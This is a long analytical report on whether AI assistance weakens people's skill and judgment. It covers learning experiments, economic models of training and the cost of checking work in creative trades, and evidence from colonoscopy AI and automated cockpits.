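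Experienced people can also fail to acquire a new skill when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI users had finished the learning task about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be chance. With only 52 participants, the true gap in quiz scores could be much smaller or larger.

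Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also measured whether people keep trying. In one experiment, 667 adults first solved three easy fraction problems alone. About half then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, ready to give the answer to anyone who asked. For the last three problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty. After exclusions, the AI group solved 71 percent of the last three problems and the control group 77 percent. The results varied with how people said they had used the assistant:

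| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | – | 77% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it were presumably among the most determined. An earlier version of the experiment found a 17-point gap between the AI and control groups, but it had screened out weak participants using problems that the AI group could solve with help. Better screening cut the gap to 6 points.

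Adults don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so the loss is probably more of patience than of skill. Supervisors need patience too. The Auckland designers accepted substandard cereal boxes even though they could still see what was wrong with them.

### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, its lead was 3.9 points.

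These gains were 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread that researchers often use to compare gains on different tests. The 0.21 gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and cheating on the first test may account for about a fifth of the 0.28 gain.

The gain depended on what students did with the AI. Chat records show that 61 percent of those who used it worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. A week later, they still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a test than students without AI. Another 9 percent had the AI do the work for them. Graders initially rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. That group had only about half a dozen students, who had chosen to work that way. The remaining users mostly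 did both.

Time may partly explain the contrast with the Turkish students. The undergraduates studied for about the same time with or without AI, but those with access spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student with a chatbot can finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on it as other students scored the same.

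Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a similar pattern in records from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are much harder to enter into one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would take a student from 70 percent correct to about 64 percent.

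On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85 percent. The researchers did not observe AI use directly, but few other causes would make scores fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones.

### Answers, hints and feedback

Judging by most of these results, AI tends to harm learning when its answer replaces the learner's attempt, and it can help when it explains something or responds to an attempt. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered people toward different ways of using the same tool. In four, steering people toward using it as a tutor raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear gain.

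Fan describes another trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. A junior designer gets similar feedback when showing a layout to a senior one.

Making the learner work harder does not always help. Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work 12.1 percent of the time, while those who also received specific directions revised theirs 27.5 percent of the time. Beginners often could not act on the questions. An AI tutor that asks a trainee whether the most important information stands out won't help much if he doesn't know how to make it stand out.

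The rule is plausible but unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but in the studies Fan reviewed they never randomly assigned whether the person or the tool did the thinking. The choice of tool doesn't settle this, because a student can click through hints without thinking or check a complete answer line by line. Tool designers may be able to get people to do more of the thinking without withholding answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), for example, reports that feedback prompting people to monitor their own thinking led them to leave less of it to an AI assistant.

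How much people learn from working with AI also depends on what they already know. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. Perhaps the seniors could see why the AI's wording was better than their own, while the juniors just accepted it.

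This is some of the best evidence on practicing professionals, and it suggests that they don't lose skill, at least over three months. Riva and colleagues also note that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant stopped working. These results are reassuring for the art director, but the juniors' result is not reassuring for her successor.

Much of the evidence that AI makes professionals think less is self-reported. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described their own critical thinking when using generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But someone who thinks less about a routine email may still think well about a contract.

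People can also misjudge what AI does for them. Contractor and Reyes's control group expected that AI would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Yet the AI studies covered by *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers the review found concerned AI, and its initial search ended in August 2025, so it misses most of the 2026 experiments.

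### Doing is not judging

A supervisor has to look at work she did not make and say what is wrong with it. Even the good experiments mostly measure other abilities, such as solving fraction problems, writing an essay or thinking of uses for a tire.

If judging creative work depends on being able to make it, people who get worse at making it will eventually get worse at judging it. But that dependence is the third step in the argument that AI erodes expertise, so using it to interpret these experiments would assume what still needs to be proved. The English teachers who rated stories much as professional writers did give us a reason to doubt that judgment depends on making. Someone who reviews AI drafts all day might even become a better critic while their own writing declines.

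Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to testing supervision. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the quiz concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which the researchers considered the most important abilities for overseeing code written by AI. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging, which requires people to notice that code is wrong and work out why. This is the strongest experimental evidence in this report that learning with AI can weaken later supervision. But it comes from one short learning session, and it may not apply to creative work such as poster design, which can't be tested for whether it works as code can.

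The student experiment with ChatGPT included a small test of creative judgment. After listing their ideas, participants picked the one they thought most creative, and Liu and colleagues measured how far its score fell below that of the person's best idea. On the first day after ChatGPT was withdrawn, the average shortfall in novelty was 1.03 points for former users and 0.97 for the others, so five days of AI use had not noticeably affected the former users' ability to pick their own best idea. However, choosing among one's own ideas is easier to practice than criticizing someone else's layout.

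Some evidence from outside creative work covers unaided checking by endoscopists and the flying skills of pilots who use automation. Fact-checking is closer to the art director's job because the checker reads finished material and decides whether to accept it. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people judged news more accurately with an AI's help but showed no detectable improvement on their own. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether AI caused the decline.

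### Testing whether assisted checking teaches people to check

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol that would include the missing comparison. Participants first judge some claims alone, and the researchers then randomly assign them to one of four activities:

1. The AI gives its verdict and explanation before the participant makes a judgment.
2. The AI shows evidence, the participant makes a judgment, and then the AI gives its verdict.
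3. The participant checks similar claims without AI.
4. The participant spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.

A week or two later, everyone judges new claims without AI. New claims are essential, because people might simply remember the old ones. The main result is the transfer effect:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after the comparison activity

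Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people later reach 70 percent accuracy after practicing with AI, 70 percent after practicing alone and 60 percent after no practice. The transfer effect is then zero compared with practicing alone, but 10 percentage points compared with not practicing. Both figures matter to a studio, because trainees who would otherwise have practiced by hand would end up no less skilled, while those who would otherwise have had no training post would end up more skilled.

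The protocol also measures how much the tool helps while people are using it. After the practice session, the researchers randomly switch the AI on for some new claims and off for others. Trattner calls the difference in accuracy the tool-removal cost. The name is misleading, because a large difference may just mean that the tool is good. People can do much better with a calculator without having become worse at arithmetic.

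A study that Trattner uses as an illustration shows how easily such research can go wrong. In it, 552 American adults practiced checking health claims, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge 16 new ones. People who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and if anything slightly worse. But the result was too uncertain to show that the two methods were equally good, and the study had no group without practice.

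Participants also always used the AI before working without it, so tiredness might explain part of their drop in accuracy. Because the AI was always right, they could learn from its advice but couldn't practice catching bad advice, which supervisors need to do.

### A decisive study for graphic designers

No one seems to have run such a test in a creative trade. Graphic design would be a good choice, because researchers can put a fault into a layout without changing anything else. A convincing study would cover both beginners, who may never acquire the skill, and experienced designers, who may lose it.

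The beginners would be newly hired juniors, randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training for a year:

| Group | What the juniors do |
|---|---|
| Making | Produce layouts by hand, without generative tools |
| Choosing | Generate layouts, select the best and correct them |
| Attempt first | Make their own layout, then generate others and compare |
| Criticism | Explain faults in other people's and generated layouts, without making or fixing any |

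Every group would get the same hours and the same amount of feedback from senior designers. Otherwise, a group might do better only because it got more attention. Agencies could not leave some juniors untrained, so the study would lack Trattner's fourth group, but a test on the first day would provide a baseline for measuring how much each junior learned.

A study of experienced designers would need to last at least two years, because skills built over decades may fade slowly. Few studios would ban generative tools for that long just for research. But a large company planning to introduce them could randomly choose which offices get them first. The designers would take the same tests before the change and every six months afterwards. Researchers could then compare those who had stopped making layouts themselves with those who had not yet started using the tools.

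The main test would use 60 new layouts, each with a written brief. Half would contain one planted fault, and the rest would be sound so that a designer who objects to everything wouldn't get a perfect score. The faults would be factual, such as a wrong concert date; technical, such as colors that fail to overlap for printing; or matters of craft, such as a sponsor's logo that readers notice before the date. Researchers would confirm the craft faults by showing members of the public versions with and without the fault and asking what they saw first. A separate set would contain several layouts that are fine individually but share a borrowed composition.

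Designers would work without AI. The main outcome would be the share of faults they catch, reported alongside the share of sound layouts they wrongly reject. Senior designers who did not know which group each participant was in would judge whether the participant's explanation of a fault was good enough for someone else to fix it. Participants would also repair some faults and make one layout from scratch, to show whether their ability to make layouts and their ability to judge them decline together.

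Faults are rarer in real work than in the main test, and people who expect one in every second layout will look harder than usual. The researchers should also slip a few faults into several hundred ordinary layouts over a week, with the studio's consent and a check before anything reaches a client. Someone who does well on the main test but misses these faults still has the skill and isn't using it, like the recruiters who trusted an accurate AI too much.

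The study would be expensive, but its size would be manageable. If juniors' catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 36 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. If a fifth of participants left, the four groups would need 180 recruits, or about 6 percent of the people aged 25 and under at the British agencies in the IPA's census. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many. British agencies could perhaps pay for some of the training with the apprenticeship levy funds they leave unspent.

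If the criticism group caught and explained faults as well as the making group, the argument for worry would fail at its fourth step, and D&AD's plan to train juniors through critique would have good evidence behind it. To show that the groups did equally well, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as equal, because failing to find a difference could just mean the study was too small. If experienced designers became worse at making layouts but still judged them well, studios could worry less about their current art directors and more about their trainees. If the choosing group fell behind while the attempt-first group did not, a studio could protect its juniors' judgment by having them sketch before they open the generator.

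## Economic models of how the supply of competent judges runs down

If a studio has its juniors sketch before they use a generative tool, it pays for the extra hours, but a rival can then hire those juniors. Economists have built several models of what happens when many firms must decide whether to pay for such training. The models contain little data, but they show what would have to be true for competent judges to become scarce.

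Suppose, with invented figures, that a junior designer costs a studio £30,000 a year in salary and £10,000 in senior colleagues' time. She cuts out backgrounds and prepares layouts that would otherwise cost the studio £40,000, so training her costs nothing overall. If an image generator can do the same work for £2,000, her routine work saves the studio only that much, and employing her costs a net £38,000 a year. The studio may never recover that money, because she may leave first. At the 27.6 percent staff turnover that the IPA found in creative and other non-media agencies, she would have about a 38 percent chance of still being there after three years.

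If twenty studios hire from the same pool of designers, one that stops training shrinks the future pool by a twentieth but keeps all the money it saves. The other nineteen have the same incentive. If all twenty stop, they will eventually compete for the same few experienced people. Managers may not see this shortage coming because, as *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) points out, lower labor costs show up quickly in a firm's finances and lost judgment does not.

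### How juniors paid for their training

The economist Gary Becker explained why firms hesitate to teach skills that workers can take to a competitor. Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, describes how professional firms got around this. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which paid for her training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

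Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out which apprenticeship earns the teacher most when the contract can't fully guarantee payment for the training. The teacher first gives the novice enough free training to produce 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the efficient output. The novice earns the remaining knowledge by working. Because the teacher profits from spreading out the lessons, the apprenticeship lasts longer than it should.

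Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. Whether it survives depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above *e*, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below *e*, according to *Training in the Age of AI*, seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make careers collapse.

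For example, if a trained designer produces £150,000 of work a year and a novice who barely outperforms the AI produces £50,000, the ratio is 3 and the career is safe. If the AI improves until a novice must produce £75,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. But if the AI also lets the trained designer produce £225,000, the ratio returns to 3. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

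Generative tools may not be making the best workers more valuable in every creative field. After ChatGPT appeared, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI did no better than the rest, which suggests that clients were not paying much more for what the best people could do with the tools. Rayo suggests that trainees could repay employers for their training by accepting lower pay afterwards, or that governments could offer grants or loans. He prefers better education, so that graduates start out above the AI's level.

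### What checking costs when experience declines

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, connect the loss of junior work to the cost of supervising machines. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) With simpler letters than theirs, the cost of checking one piece of work is:

*c* = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

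Here *c* is the checking cost, *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience and *t* is the feedback delay, which is the time until people find out whether the work was right. A longer delay raises the cost because the checker remains responsible for an undiscovered error all that time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result. For example, an art director can tell before a concert that people will overlook the date in its advertisement.

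A firm pays for checking only if *c* is below its checking budget, which depends on how much a mistake would cost it. Hospitals and banks have large budgets because they face lawsuits and regulators, while a café printing a flyer has almost no budget for checking.

Experience is a stock that practice builds up and time wears away:

yearly change in *S* = *k* × *E*ᵞ × (*R* + *σP*)¹⁻ᵞ − *dS*

| Symbol | Meaning |
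|---|---|
| *E* | Time spent on formal education |
| *R* | Time spent on routine work |
| *P* | Time spent on simulated practice |
| *σ* | How much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of routine work, from 0 to 1 |
| *γ* | The weight of theory compared with practice, from 0 to 1 |
| *k* | A constant that converts learning time into experience |
| *d* | The share of experience lost each year |

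Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. A person with a degree and no practice at all would gain no experience. Over time *S* settles at the level where yearly gains equal yearly losses:

long-run *S* = (*k* ÷ *d*) × *E*ᵞ × (*R* + *σP*)¹⁻ᵞ

Suppose, for illustration, that theory has a weight of 0.3, education stays fixed and nobody uses simulation. A junior does 1,000 hours of routine work a year until a generative tool takes over 80 percent of it. Long-run experience falls to 0.2^0.7, or about 32 percent, of its former level. At a fixed wage, checking then costs about three times as much. The table assumes that checking a poster originally cost £40.

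| Situation | Routine hours | Simulated hours | Long-run experience | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | £40 |
| Tool does 80% of routine work | 200 | 0 | 32% | £123 |
| Simulation replaces the lost hours | 200 | 800 | 70% | £57 |
| Simulation restores all the experience | 200 | 1,600 | 100% | £40 |

In this example, an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of routine work (*σ* = 0.5), so 800 hours of simulation count as 400 hours of routine work. If the studio budgets £100 for checking a poster, it will stop checking in the second case and continue in the third.

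Making up for the lost practice through education alone would require *E* to be 43 times as large. The result depends heavily on the weight given to theory. With a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, experience would fall only to 62 percent of its original level. Catalini and colleagues also give a simpler version in which experience is proportional to total practice, so the same cut would lower experience to 20 percent and make checking five times as expensive.

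The cost also depends on the checker's wage. If experienced checkers become scarce and demand more money, the cost will more than triple. Less experienced checkers, however, usually earn less. Catalini and colleagues consider a case in which wages rise faster than experience, so that a veteran's check costs more than a beginner's despite being quicker. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper. But the formula leaves out how good the check is. A studio with inexperienced staff will probably pay £40 or less for a glance that misses the fault in a poster, rather than £123 for a proper check.

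The feedback delay also fits some faults better than others. People will notice a wrong date on a concert poster by the night of the concert at the latest, but they may never settle whether the poster was dull.

### Practice on simulated jobs

Catalini and colleagues are fairly optimistic that AI will generate realistic practice simulations suited to each learner, much as a flight simulator can stage emergencies that a pilot rarely meets. A design school could generate posters with known faults and tell trainees which faults they missed. A studio could also use old jobs from its archive, because it already knows how the clients and the public reacted.

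The cost is harder to deal with. Juniors used to earn money for the studio while they learned from routine work, but someone has to pay for simulated hours. In the last row of the table, a junior spends 1,800 hours a year on routine and simulated practice to learn what 1,000 hours of routine work used to teach. That is roughly a full-time job, and only 200 of those hours produce work a client will buy.

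Catalini and colleagues also argue that simulation can bring people up to the current state of knowledge but not beyond it, because a machine could automate any task that people can simulate perfectly. Even so, an imperfect simulation can teach, and most trainees need to reach the current standard before they can improve on it. But a trainee who practices only on past jobs may not recognize a good poster in a style that nobody has tried.

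### When corrections train the replacement

Experts can also reduce the future demand for their own skill. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. Each time an expert corrects a machine, the correction may become training data for the next version. They split the growth of the knowledge available to machines into two parts:

growth in knowledge = research + *β* × *V*

*V* is the time experts spend directing and checking machines, and *β* is the rate at which software captures what they know. Research depends on existing knowledge and on people's working time. As this knowledge grows, more tasks become cheap to automate. Experts might do better if they all refused to share what they know, but each has a reason to accept payment for sharing it, since a competitor will otherwise take the money.

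Translators already produce such data. A post-editor who changes "moved to NeXT" to "turned to NeXT" leaves a record of both the faulty sentence and its correction. An art director who asks a generator for a smaller logo leaves a similar record, if the company that runs the tool keeps it.

This mechanism partly offsets the shortage, because people no longer need to catch a mistake if corrections have trained the tool to stop making it. It works less well for faults that are poorly recorded. A log may record that the art director rejected a layout, but not that she did so because three other venues had used the same idea. As the tool learns to avoid common faults, the remaining ones may need more experienced judges, when juniors have had less practice. Catalini and colleagues leave this feedback out of their core model, so we can't tell from it which effect would be larger.

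### Juniors who keep their jobs but learn less

Automation could slow the spread of expertise even if no junior loses a job. Ide (2026) makes this argument in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, using a model he first circulated in 2025. In the model, novices learn by working beside an expert and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts each train several novices, so every new generation of experts is better than the last.

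In the model, the long-run growth rate depends on how many novices each expert takes on:

growth per generation = *n*ᶿ − 1

Here *n* is the number of novices per expert, and *θ* is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's example, *θ* is 0.5 and automation lowers *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68 percent, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts can afford to produce. But growth falls from about 30 percent per generation to about 10 percent. By the third generation after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

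With a generative tool, a leading art director who once needed three juniors on each project might need only two. The third trains under a weaker art director at a weaker studio and later passes on that weaker training. She might have been willing to pay for a place at the better studio, but she has no savings and can't borrow against skills she hasn't yet acquired, so the most she can offer is to work for nothing. The leading art director therefore has no reason to consider the junior's future earnings when deciding whether to replace her with the tool.

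The result can reverse if AI saves experts enough time. Suppose the leading art director used to run four projects with three juniors on each, so she trained 12. If AI reduces the number of juniors needed to two per project and she still runs four projects, she trains eight. If it also lets her supervise seven projects, she trains 14, and good practice spreads faster than before.

Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but he acknowledges that it shows weaker junior employment and doesn't track where those juniors go. There are anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. In creative work, some employers told D&AD that they have less time to look after juniors, which doesn't suggest that the best seniors are taking on more of them.

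Under the assumption that novices copy their mentors, having a few stars train more of the next generation may raise standards in creative work, but it may also spread one person's taste and make more of the work look alike.

### Why firms might not notice the loss

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) shows why a group of firms might have little incentive to agree to keep training people, though in principle they could. In its model, workers learn from the tasks that firms leave to them and later become managers. Managers create new tasks using their skill and the same technology that automates old ones.

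When on-the-job learning matters enough, the economy can settle into either a stable state where firms automate less and workers learn a lot, or one where firms automate more and workers learn little or nothing. Workers are better off in the first state, but profits are about the same in both, so owners would have little reason to prefer either.

Cheaper AI affects these states in opposite ways. If a generator makes animated posters affordable, a studio with skilled managers might offer them to every small venue in town and hire juniors to adapt them. That extra junior work would then produce more skilled managers. In the low-learning state, cheaper AI mostly replaces juniors.

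For this reason, Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a general tax on AI. They recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate. This would be hard to apply in a studio, where a designer may use the same generator for both purposes.

### Knowledge that a whole trade shares

A trade also depends on knowledge that no single firm owns. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of a particular situation. People usually acquire both at once. A designer who works out why a poster fails learns how to fix it and also learns something about posters in general, some of which she passes on to others.

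If an AI tells a designer how to fix a poster, she makes less effort and has less knowledge to pass on. Each designer may still make better decisions with the AI. But as designers pass on less, general knowledge declines, which makes their own efforts less rewarding, so they make even less effort.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a reply to this paper, reduce the process to a simple relationship:

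long-run shared knowledge = *λ* × average effort ÷ *δ*

In this formula, *λ* is how much an hour of effort adds to shared knowledge, and *δ* is the share of that knowledge people lose each period. If effort halves, shared knowledge eventually halves too. If that decline causes effort to drop further, shared knowledge will fall again.

In the original model, shared knowledge can vanish only if AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply as it improves. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, beyond a certain point, more accurate AI can make people worse off, and they suggest limiting its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know always help in the model. If AI can generate some new knowledge without people, some shared knowledge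 survives the collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi object that popular accounts treated this possibility as a certainty. The paper doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, though its conclusion depends on the strength of that response. They accept that there is some supporting evidence. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, or spent the time they saved on harder problems that others will learn from. If people systematically spent the saved time on such problems, the mechanism would fail.

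In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and assumes everyone has the same preferences. Both simplifications matter in a craft, where older members often keep teaching and some people enjoy the work enough to do it the slow way.

Designers' effort doesn't always fall as AI improves. Many of the designers Dowsett interviewed kept refusing to use AI for ideas. A subtitler earning $1.50 a minute has less freedom to refuse. Shared knowledge could therefore survive in some parts of a trade and decline in others. Studios could help by publishing detailed critiques of their own work, which is much easier to introduce than a cap on the accuracy of AI.

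### What routine work teaches

Catalini and colleagues count every hour of routine work equally, but a junior probably learns very little from cutting out a soloist from a background for the five-hundredth time and may learn a lot from deciding where to put the date. If most of the 800 hours in the example were spent on repetitive work like the cutouts, experience would fall by much less than 68 percent.

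Part of the routine work juniors did compensated firms for training them, rather than being training itself. Garicano and Rayo's result that apprenticeships last too long implies that juniors could learn the same amount in less time. So when a tool takes over the routine work, a trade may lose more of the funding for training than of the training itself. In that case, subsidies would help, but restoring the old tasks would not.

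Research on judges suggests that other kinds of practice can be valuable. The English teachers whose ratings were close to those of professional writers had presumably marked far more stories than they had written. In the formula, their marking would count as practice with a high *σ*. By contrast, creating acts seems to have given the circus managers no lasting advantage.

Nobody has measured *σ* for a creative trade. The proposed trial of junior designers would come close to measuring it for critique. A value near 1 would mean that critique could replace most of the lost practice hour for hour.

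### How fast experience runs down

The rate of loss, *d*, determines how quickly experience falls, but not the percentage by which it eventually falls. The next table continues the illustrative example, in which the tool takes over 80 percent of routine work and experience falls toward 32 percent of its original level.

| Experience lost each year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
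|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 91% | 82% | 70% |
| 10% | 88% | 73% | 57% | 42% |
| 30% | 70% | 47% | 36% | 33% |

For a whole trade, the rate of loss includes both forgetting and retirement. If careers last about 35 years, retirement alone removes roughly 3 percent of people a year. In the experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers showed no loss of skill over three months, which is some evidence against the fastest rate.

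A slow decline in total experience can hide a gap in a particular age group. A trade with many 55-year-olds and few 30-year-olds may seem well supplied until the older group retires. D&AD's prediction of a shortage of senior staff in 2031 is about such a gap, and a model with a single stock of experience can't represent it.

### Whether pay gives a warning

A shortage should correct itself if it raises experts' pay early enough. Higher pay would attract recruits and give firms a reason to train them. But this requires buyers to recognize expertise, and Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, explains why they may stop trying. Buyers have a reason to inspect work only if:

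*g* × Δ*q* is at least as large as the cost of inspection

In this condition, *g* is how reliably, on a scale from 0 to 1, inspection separates skilled work from cheap imitations, and Δ*q* is how much more the skilled work is worth. Suppose a skilled illustration is worth £200 to a publisher and a generated one £100. Inspection that is 60 percent reliable is then worth up to £60. If inspection costs £80, the publisher will skip it and pay an average price for everything.

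With equal numbers of both kinds, that price is £150, so illustrators who need £170 to make a living will leave. Once skilled work makes up only a quarter of the supply, the price falls to £125 even though skill has become scarcer, and more illustrators leave.

Cao points to online platforms, which mostly reward attention regardless of how the work was made. YouTube, for example, says that labeling a video as AI-generated doesn't limit its audience or its earnings. Deezer is an exception, since it keeps fully generated tracks out of its recommendations. The argument is also weaker where audiences actually like both kinds of work equally, because Δ*q* is then close to zero and buyers aren't overlooking anything they value.

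Translation seems to fit Cao's account. Low rates for post-editing drove many experienced translators away, and rates didn't rise to bring them back. But in the wider American economy, employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on tacit knowledge, so some employers can still recognize that knowledge.

Starting salaries are also an unreliable guide to how much a job teaches. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, entry-level workers earn more in the low-learning state than in the high-learning one. Even accurate pay signals may come too late. If a good art director takes ten years to train, higher pay during a shortage in 2036 can't bring in someone who should have started in 2026. Counting the juniors who work beside experienced people would give an earlier warning, and the IPA could collect this figure in its annual census.

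## What the creative case implies for human oversight of AI elsewhere

Nobody has measured how years of supervising a generator affect an art director's judgment. Researchers in medicine and aviation have come closer, because they can count what people miss. They have tested experienced doctors who use AI to help find growths in the bowel, and experienced airline pilots who work with automation.

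### Doctors who search with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648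 in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program during it, on January 1, 2022. The centers filled the free places with people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The doctors were busier and may have seen patients with fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this time can make a large difference.

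Lost skill seems to be an incomplete explanation. With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. In the 44 trials that Zhou cites, such software raised detection from about 37 to 45 percent. If only the doctors' skill had changed, the software would probably have made up more of the loss.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

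| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this differs from the Polish result because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had lost it altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the explanation is more than a team's defense of its own result. People may look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover when it is gone. In that case their skill would be unused, as with the recruiters who relied on an accurate AI, rather than lost.

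The trial could have missed a modest decline because it had few doctors and its measure left out the smallest polyps. It also can't show whether the less experienced doctors would have learned more without the software, because it had no comparison group working without it over the same period. On average, 17 months passed between these doctors' first and third phases, and some of them should still have been improving with practice. Three of the seven doctors in this group did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

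*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at a single center that also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, but weaker ones did not, a pattern similar to that of the senior and junior patent lawyers. Some of the study's authors had developed the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. So far, there is only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose the ability to find adenomas, and slightly better evidence that they sometimes don't use it.

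### What pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than creative workers have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practiced with all the main aids off.

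The pilots could still scan the instruments and hold a course, though they were a little rusty. They were much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which a flight computer normally does for them. Without it, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing with no significant error. Seven were at least two nautical miles off when they reached, or announced, the point for abandoning the landing.

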